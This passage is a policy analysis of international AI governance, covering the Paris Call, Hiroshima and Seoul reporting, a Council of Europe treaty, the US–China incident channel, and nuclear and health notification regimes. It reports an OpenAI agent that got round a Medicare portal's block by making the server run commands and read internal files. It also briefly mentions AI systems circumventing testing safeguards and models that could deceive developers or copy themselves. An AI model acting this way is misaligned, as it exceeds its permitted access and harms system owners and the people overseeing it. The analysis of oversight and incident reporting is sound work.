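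Mandatory testing would be a means of control if a bad result could stop a release, but the leaders didn't say what should happen to a model that failed. They also addressed the demand to companies, although only a government can force an unwilling company to accept a test. The Hindustan Times pointed out that the call is not binding and creates no mandatory global testing regime.

Five of the six governments that signed the Paris Call, all except France, had already backed the September text. They demanded mandatory testing in September but accepted testing "where appropriate" in November. The obvious explanation is that ten companies signed the second text and none signed the first, since it is easier to demand testing of companies than to get them to promise it. French preferences may also have played a part, because France hosted the November meeting and had not joined the September call.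 Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautioned at the time that declining to sign was different from opposing the principle.

António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, welcomed the September call on the day it appeared, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). On 23 November he asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The Paris Call has no such deadline, but a secretary-general can't bind the members to one.

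Burnham has a similar timetable. He wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims for the compact: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The independent checks would be a form of verification. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that Burnham has acknowledged the world can't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

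### Limits that governments have not agreed

Outside these declarations, people have proposed actual limits on AI, including one on computing power. It would cap the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model, or require a licence above some threshold. As with a coffee export quota, there is something physical to count. Training a large model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could compare a company's report with chip sales, power use or data centre records. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, so a fixed cap would gradually allow more capable models.

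A capability limit would restrict what a model can do. Governments might, for example, forbid the release of any model that gives substantial help with building a biological weapon, or forbid training beyond a certain level until the developer has shown adequate safeguards. This aims more directly at the danger but is harder to verify, because the result depends on which tests people run and how hard they try to draw out the ability. The September call warned that AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards.

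Both kinds of limit would create a restraint problem, because a developer that secretly trained a stronger model could gain an advantage over those that held back. Both limits would therefore need fast inspections and a response that the other parties were willing to use.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent figures supported, asked for international prohibitions on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. Its supporters launched it at the United Nations General Assembly session that opened in September 2025 and wanted governments to reach a political agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any such prohibition.

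Støre has compared the institution he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Most countries that accept the agency's nuclear inspections have also promised, in a separate treaty, not to build nuclear weapons, so its inspectors have a rule to check against. An AI agency set up before any limit existed could verify companies' reports, but it couldn't find anyone in breach of a limit.

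### Whether voluntary terms are a good start

Florian Martin-Bariteau, the Ottawa law professor who complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, has no objection to its contents and told Global News that the statement was what people needed. He objects that voluntary standards for the AI industry have already failed and that Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada doesn't seem to like regulators. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, also thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

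Martin-Bariteau's worry about Canada has some support. The government had also made a voluntary agreement with AI companies on noise and pollution from data centres. Shortly before signing the Paris Call, Carney announced a $1.6 billion public investment in Cohere. Canada is therefore supposed to oversee a developer in which it has a large financial interest. This makes the promise of national oversight less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Canada will be lenient.

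Matthias Spielkamp, director of the German civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the September call's whole approach, arguing that negotiating a worldwide agreement takes years while companies carry on undisturbed. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he instead wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing AI and computer-crime laws and to threaten executives with prison or companies with fines in the billions. This is a good argument against waiting for a treaty, but a weaker one against the Paris Call, which governments can sign while also enforcing their own laws. The danger is that ministers will use the declaration as an excuse for not enforcing them.

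The defenders' case depends largely on who might join. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that Stubb hopes to bring in both the United States and China, and that he left the form of the new institution open so that doubts about the United Nations wouldn't block the initiative. The organisers also chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown in AI development. Carney has conceded that the American government disagrees with him, but stresses that American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic support these initiatives. On this view, a voluntary text lets governments deal directly with companies whose own government won't take part.

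So far, the loose terms have attracted companies much more than governments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, which they could not have done with a treaty among six governments. But the terms were still too specific for Japan, and the United States, China and Google did not sign either. Fifteen of the twenty countries behind the stricter September call are missing from the Paris list. They may not have been at the meeting, and some could still sign, but their absence makes it hard to argue that governments were waiting for softer wording.

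The promise to share warnings also had a small test in the first weeks. On 30 November, Canada revealed that intruders had entered government networks, apparently with the help of AI tools, and it later confirmed that they had stolen information. Carney said he had discussed the problem with President Trump, Macron and Burnham. Of the three, only Macron leads a government that signed the Paris Call. Leaders evidently will talk after a serious incident, but here they used ordinary diplomatic contacts that they would have had without the declaration.

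The technical work gives the defenders a stronger argument. Governments can't agree on a capability limit until they agree on how to measure the capability, which requires comparable test results. The Coffee Study Group's research served a similar purpose before the quota treaty of 1962. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. If developers begin to report against such standards, governments would have a basis for a limit, though they would still need the political will to set one.

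## AI companies' reports under the Hiroshima framework and the Seoul commitments

AI companies have filed two rounds of public reports under an earlier international agreement. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI by the end of that year. The code lists eleven actions, including finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly on what a system can do, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. G7 ministers promised in March 2024 to monitor how companies applied the code (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026). They gave the job to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which opened a reporting scheme in February 2025.

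### What companies answer and what the OECD checks

Any organisation that develops or uses advanced AI may submit a report if it is based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or a country that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Bogen and colleagues point out that these rules exclude organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. The rules probably also exclude Chinese companies.

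The first questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections. Companies described how they classify risks, how they test a model before it leaves development, who can access their unreleased model weights, and what they do for the UN's development goals. Most questions concerned whether a company has a practice and how it works, and very few concerned results. For example, companies had to say whether they use incident reports to identify risks and which kinds of test results they publish. They didn't have to list any incidents or supply the test results, so a company could answer every question truthfully without revealing any faults in its models.

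Companies attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff then confirm that each company is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. They "will not assess or verify the substance", so the process does not include verification in the sense used earlier. The OECD may privately ask for more information, but it publishes the answers as it receives them.

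A company that never submits a report faces no penalty. The OECD can remove a participant from its public list of names and logos if the participant goes more than a year without reporting, supplies false information or acts contrary to what it reported. This is a very mild form of enforcement, and nobody is assigned to check the reports for false statements. It also applies only to companies that chose to report, so a company that wants to hide something takes less risk by not participating.

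### Who reported in 2025 and 2026

The OECD's public table lists 25 reports for 2025 and 35 for the first eleven months of 2026. Sixteen organisations filed in both years, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine from 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, did not file again, although one of them, TELUS Digital, belongs to a company that did.

By the end of November, all nine had gone more than twelve months without a new report. Fourteen of the sixteen organisations that did return had also let more than twelve months pass, first reporting by April 2025 and filing again only between June and September 2026. The OECD caused much of that delay because it was revising the questionnaire, and it launched the new version on 28 May 2026. Still, applying the yearly rule strictly would have meant delisting almost every participating organisation.

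At the launch, more than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version (OECD, 2026). About twenty of them had filed by the end of November. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral had pledged but not filed. The OECD first asked organisations that wanted to be in its next analysis to report by 1 September, but it now accepts reports until 15 January 2027, so the three may still file. Anthropic filed although it wasn't on the list of pledges.

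The growth came largely from France. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. Organisations in Japan, which started the process, supplied nine of the first 25 reports. Organisations seem to report when their own government promotes the scheme, so the habit may not last. The United States, which didn't sign the Paris Call, is due to hold the G7 presidency in 2027.

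The number of reports can also grow without more of them covering frontier models. The newcomers include RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and a Korean preparatory school has filed twice. Meta and xAI have never filed, and neither has any Chinese company. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* called the first year's total modest for a framework that the G7's major economies had backed.

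### What readers found in the reports

The OECD was fairly positive about the first 20 reports. Its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, describes secure testing environments, board-level oversight and, among developers of highly capable models, thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Few organisations had made much progress on technical methods of marking AI-generated content. The OECD acknowledges that comparability was "sometimes limited", partly because the scheme accepts everyone from frontier developers to small teams.

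Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports and received 110 survey responses. They found most answers high-level and difficult to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. Organisations described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Thirteen wrote about company-wide policy, ten mixed that with information on particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models, so readers often couldn't compare two developers.

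The reports varied just as much in length. In Bogen and colleagues' table, Microsoft's report is 60 pages long, OpenAI's is 30, Google's is 28, the Korean school's is 14 and Anthropic's is 10. Length is a poor measure of candour, and a short report may link to long documents elsewhere. But companies can change or delete those documents, which makes it hard to check later what the documents originally contained. Bogen and colleagues suspect that developers under the closest public scrutiny may give less detail, even though they have the staff to give more.

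The Brookings Institution, which published the study with the Center for Democracy and Technology, receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. One co-author later joined Amazon's cloud business. If anything, these ties make the study's criticism of large developers more credible, since they might have softened its recommendations.

The OECD added tick-boxes to the 2026 version in response to the complaints about comparability, as its *Inside AI risk management* explains. The answers are now easier to count. Of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September, 26 build or deploy AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 20 of the 26 reported specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight of the 26 described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data that an agent can reach.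 The other 18 may also do this without having reported it, and nobody has checked whether the eight do what they described.

Participants don't want the reports ranked. Researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants and presented a draft system for scoring reports at a meeting in Tokyo. The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* describes strong objections from several people there, who said rankings would distort incentives and discourage participation. The objection is reasonable, because a company that discloses more gives its critics more to use. But reputation is the main reward for reporting, and it can't work well if readers can't tell careful companies from careless ones.

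The scheme survives, and four leading developers have reported twice, but its effect is harder to identify. Several participants told interviewers that preparing the report had made them sort out who was responsible for what. That is a real but small change, and it is not evidence that anyone ran an extra test or delayed a model. Other pressures may also explain what companies now do. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noticed that many of the reports cite European Union law as a guide to their AI governance.

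### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, were more demanding. Each company promised that by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework setting out how it would assess severe risks from its models and what it would do about them. The signatories listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) include Google, Meta, OpenAI, the Chinese company Zhipu and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

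Companies also promised to stop work on a model if they couldn't reduce its risks sufficiently, Tech Monitor reported. This is closer to a means of control than anything in the Hiroshima code, but each company decides for itself how much risk is too much, so there is no agreed limit. The companies promised transparency too, but according to DailyAI's *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules* (2024), they could withhold details if disclosing them would increase risks or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

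Nobody was responsible for collecting the frameworks, but METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compiled a list on its own initiative. By then four companies had joined the original 16, making 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which is undated but matches the position in early 2025, lists frameworks from 11 of the 20, including one that xAI still called a draft. Ten of the original 16 had published a framework. Of the 20, seven had published nothing, and IBM and Samsung had published documents that only partly met the commitment.

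| Company | Safety framework by early 2025 | Hiroshima report, 2025 | Hiroshima report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Draft | No | No |
| Mistral | No | No | No |

Mistral accepted the Seoul commitments, pledged in May 2026 to file a Hiroshima report, and signed the Paris Call that November. A company can evidently join new voluntary agreements without having delivered on its earlier promises.

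The timing of the frameworks is some evidence that the commitments had an effect. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs in February 2025, shortly before or during the Paris summit. Some of them would probably have written a framework eventually, but six companies are very unlikely to have finished in the same few days without a deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the summit can't have caused those.

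### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

By late 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

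Most companies used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. If a company promises to stop when risk becomes "severe" but doesn't define "severe," outsiders can't show that it has broken the promise.

The scores depend heavily on the criteria used. Stelling and colleagues work or have worked at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies. They took their criteria from an earlier paper on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which had decades to develop their rules. The scores are also based on what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

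Companies have kept revising their frameworks. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, listed 2025 versions from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Google's was its third. Revision is sensible when models change quickly, but Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Several companies also judge their risks relative to what competitors are doing. If one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs while still following their own frameworks.

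Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but said that regulation would have to accompany them, and to some extent it has. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. A voluntary reporting goal has thus helped prepare the way for enforceable law, which may be its largest effect. However, a company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to write vaguer ones.

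### Scoring companies on an earlier set of promises

The most detailed check on whether companies keep voluntary AI commitments covers eight that they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. One indicator was whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They gave each of the 16 signatories a point for an indicator only if the company's own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

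The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. Apple scored lowest at 13 percent, though it had signed only in July 2024 and so had five months to act. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero for protecting its model weights may have good security that it prefers not to describe, and some signatories, such as Salesforce and Palantir, are not mainly model developers. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence. The study therefore measures what companies can be shown to have done, and they may have done more.

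It also can't show what the commitments changed. OpenAI might have tested its models in the same way without promising the White House anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to settle that question, but nobody had set up such a follow-up in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded. The commitments were not, so they formally remain in place, but no one monitors them.

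More recent grades suggest that companies' practices can worsen as well as improve. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI and Mistral, both Seoul signatories, received failing grades, as did the Chinese company DeepSeek. The reviewers also noted that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all once banned military uses of their models but had gradually reversed those bans since 2024. The bans were separate from the Seoul commitments, but their reversal shows how easily a company can withdraw a restriction it imposed on itself.

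### A binding treaty with reports

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wrote a treaty instead. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in May 2024, requires governments that ratify it to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it doesn't limit how capable a model may be.

Ratification of the Council of Europe's AI treaty has been slow. According to the Council of Europe (2026), the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. A signature alone doesn't oblige a government to report. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and takes effect at the start of the month after a further three months have passed (BABL AI, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*).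 The treaty table in the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Albania's signature but no date of entry into force for the EU, so the treaty was not in force by mid-June 2026. To be in force by 1 December, it would have needed its fifth ratification by the end of August.

Once the convention is in force, Article 24 requires each party to report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference decides the form of the reports. It can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the convention, consider amendments, hold public hearings and help parties settle disputes amicably. The convention gives it no power to inspect a company, fine a government or overrule a national decision. Governments must set up their own oversight bodies.

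Governments also have a good deal of freedom in how they deal with private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. They can apply the treaty's duties to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures", the option Ukraine chose in a declaration recorded by the Dutch government. The treaty doesn't cover national defence.

The convention has no expiry date, so it will probably survive, but nobody can yet judge participation. Even if it had entered into force on 1 December 2026, the first reports might not arrive until late 2028. Its effect will be hardest to detect in the EU, which already had the AI Act when it ratified. It would be easier to detect in a country that had no AI law and passed one in order to join.

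## Incident alerts: the US–China AI channel and earlier duties to notify

The United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call, agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. An alert is a narrow form of reporting because the sender describes a single event, usually in private, and doesn't have to account for its general practices as companies do under the Hiroshima framework.

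### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Officials from the two governments held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where they exchanged views on risks and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). They held no second round before President Biden left office.

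The United States proposed the channel. On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said he had suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026)). Bessent had just met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who leads trade talks. President Xi Jinping visited the White House four days later, and both governments then published what they had agreed.

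The White House described the US–China channel in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the three-sentence passage quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

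China's foreign ministry announced the same dialogue and incident channel but used the term "AI" for both. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", while the ministry said only that it respected the American term. The difference probably has little practical effect, since Trump uses the two terms as synonyms. It could still give an official an excuse to argue that an ordinary model's failure isn't a "super intelligence" incident.

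China's commerce ministry placed the dialogue under the existing trade consultations, with He and Bessent as leaders, and said the two had already held a first session (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). The dialogue therefore has senior leaders who meet often, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt talks about safety.

The governments also want different things from it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). They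 can still warn each other despite this disagreement, as long as neither tries to give the channel a larger role.

Trump was less enthusiastic about sharing. He told reporters on 26 September that the United States led China by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

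Bessent described the plan more fully in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, and he said the alert channel would be direct (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Either government could use it to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On that description, the warning has to come from the country that made the model, which usually knows the most about what happened but also has the most to lose by reporting it.

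China's public summary hadn't listed testing or human control as topics for the dialogue, so these were American expectations. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted that Bessent didn't say whether the channel was working yet.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, Xi said the countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the countries' overall relationship. Xinhua did not mention the incident channel.

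The next day Bessent announced on American television that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The first promise is much broader, because armed forces make far more minor decisions than major ones. Neither government included the understanding in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A defined rule of this kind would be a control lever, since it would limit what an army may do, but for now the understanding rests on Bessent's recollection of a conversation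 he took part in.

The next dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December there was no public confirmation that it had taken place, and neither government had announced that the channel was staffed or had been used. Some of this silence could be secrecy, since a government might send an alert without telling the public.

The governments haven't said which incidents are serious enough to report, who answers messages overnight, or what the recipient should do next. EconoTimes reported that Christopher LaRoche, writing for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that without agreement on these points one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was also unclear what a notification would contain. The Paris Call's clause on incident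 alerts has much the same gaps.

Experience with military hotlines suggests that a channel can exist for years with little use, and that contact can fail during a crisis. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The countries agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023 but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

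The American and Chinese armed forces are now negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents. Working groups met in Washington and Shanghai in November 2026, but progress on the text has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). The officials working on AI still have to agree on what to report, whereas militaries already know what a near-collision between two ships looks like.

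### Whether governments hear about incidents at all

A government can't pass on a warning it never received. In an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, consider this the more urgent problem. No American federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. The White House's safety accord with AI companies commits them to finding and fixing security problems, but it neither requires them to tell a regulator nor sets a deadline for doing so.

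Some American states have passed laws that require AI developers to report incidents. California's SB-53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But "critical" mostly means deaths, injuries or a real rise in the risk of a catastrophe, and the state office has no direct channel to the Chinese government.

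China's government has much more power over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin point out that it divides the supervision of AI among several agencies. Many of the people best able to judge a dangerous model work at research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's systems or internal logs.

An incident in Australia shows the delays with unusual precision. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending and tried to get data from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. When the portal blocked the request, the agent made the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026),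 which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released to parliament.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). These are the main dates in Australian time, so some fall a day later than in American accounts:

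| Event | Date (2026) | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff first notice the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Agency confirms the flaw and alerts the national cyber security centre | 15 September | 88 |
| Prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |
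| Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

Apparently nobody knew about the breach for about the first 54 days. OpenAI discovered it only when it reviewed billions of agent runs, which it began doing after its models mistakenly attacked other platforms in July. The Australian government hadn't noticed the breach either, and Albanese said the investigation would look into why (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

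OpenAI then waited about four more weeks to tell Australia, and it wrote to a mailbox that TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) describes as one for researchers who find security flaws. The message took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A hotline between governments could have shortened only those nine days, roughly a tenth of the whole delay, and only if the person who opened the email had recognised its importance.

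The case also shows how hard it is to set a threshold for reporting. Bessent proposed alerts for incidents that could affect national security. An agent that copies file names from an old statistics server would probably fall below that threshold, yet the same behaviour in a hospital or a power company could be very serious. Minor incidents are often the best warning of major ones, and governments that ask for reports only of major incidents will miss those warnings.

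Australia itself was slow to disclose the Medicare portal hack. On 21 September it joined a call for governments to share reports of serious AI incidents (Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026)). Albanese's office had known about the hack for two days by then, and he announced it three days later. Checking the facts first was reasonable, but most governments would give that reason for any delay.

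In a separate case, OpenAI spoke publicly about what it called the "wiki incident" only after Reuters had published a story. It then acknowledged that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour during training, evaluation and use (Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*).

### The nuclear accident convention of 1986

Governments have faced this problem before with radiation. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant set off radiation alarms because they were carrying contamination from outdoors. Soviet media admitted the accident only that evening.

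Five months later, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when three conditions are met:

1. The accident involves a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor, a fuel plant, a waste store or a shipment of radioactive material.
2. Radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape.
3. The release has crossed or may cross a border, and could matter for radiological safety in another state.

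The country must then notify the IAEA "forthwith", along with any states that may be affected, which it can notify directly or through the agency. It must first give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then the probable cause, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather, its own measurements and the protective steps it has taken. It must keep updating this information. Each member also names a contact point available around the clock. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily.

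These rules cover most of what the US–China channel leaves out. The IAEA also runs an Incident and Emergency Centre to pass on information quickly. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) suggests that a similar body could help countries prepare for AI emergencies. But the convention sets no penalty for failing to notify, and it gives the agency no power to enter a country and look for the source of a release.

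In early October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that doesn't occur naturally. The IAEA asked governments for information, and none reported an accident that could explain it. In November Russia's weather service published high readings from the southern Urals, near the Mayak nuclear complex. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, denied that Mayak was the source.

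Olivier Masson, of France's radiation safety institute, and dozens of colleagues assembled more than 1,300 measurements. In 2019 they concluded that the release was a major one, of about 250 terabecquerels, and that it had probably come from the southern Urals in late September 2017, most likely from the Mayak site. No country has accepted responsibility.

It is uncertain whether this breached the convention. The concentrations that reached other countries were too low to harm anyone's health, so a government could argue that the third condition was never met, even if the accident had happened on its territory. Diplomats setting a threshold for AI should expect the same argument, because the country where an accident happens is also the first to judge how serious it is.

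The rest of Europe did at least find out, because wind carried the evidence over the border to filters that Russia didn't control, and chemical analysis narrowed down the source. An AI incident leaves such evidence only when the model interacts with someone else's system, as it did in Australia. If a model deceives its developers or copies itself inside a company's own data centre, no foreign instrument will detect it.

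### The International Health Regulations

The World Health Organization (WHO) can do more when a country fails to report. Doctors in southern China saw the first cases of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, in November 2002, but the government didn't report the outbreak to WHO until February 2003. Under the rules of the time, countries had to report only a short list of diseases, and SARS, being new, wasn't on it. In 2005 governments adopted revised International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007 and bind nearly every country.

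A government now has to assess whether an outbreak has a serious impact on public health, is unusual or unexpected, carries a significant risk of international spread, or carries a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, it must notify WHO within 24 hours. A single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza is always reportable. The 24 hours start when officials finish assessing the event, so a country that is slow to assess can notify WHO very late without breaking the rule.

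WHO may also act on reports from other sources, such as journalists, doctors and foreign laboratories. It must first ask the government concerned to verify them, and that government has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries.

WHO used this power at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, its staff found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission and a post on ProMED, an international disease-alert service. WHO asked China for verification on 1 January and received an answer on 3 January, after the deadline. The world therefore learned of the outbreak sooner than if WHO had waited for a formal notification, but WHO still depended on China for details, including how easily the virus spread between people.

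Emily Chan and colleagues found in 2010 that the median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days in 1996 to about 14 in 2009. The regulations can explain at most part of this drop, since they took effect near the end of the period and the spread of online news surely helped too.

The greatest weakness of duties to notify is that other countries may penalize the one that reports. After Mexico was open about a new influenza virus in 2009, several countries stopped flights from Mexico, China quarantined Mexican travellers, and others banned pork, which doesn't transmit the disease. On 24 November 2021 South Africa reported the COVID-19 variant later named Omicron, and within days Britain, the United States and the European Union had restricted travel from southern Africa. The South African government said this amounted to punishing it for its skill at genetic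 sequencing.

Under the International Health Regulations, a country that imposes stricter measures than WHO recommends and significantly disrupts travel or trade must send WHO its scientific reasons within 48 hours. WHO can ask the country to reconsider but can't force it to.

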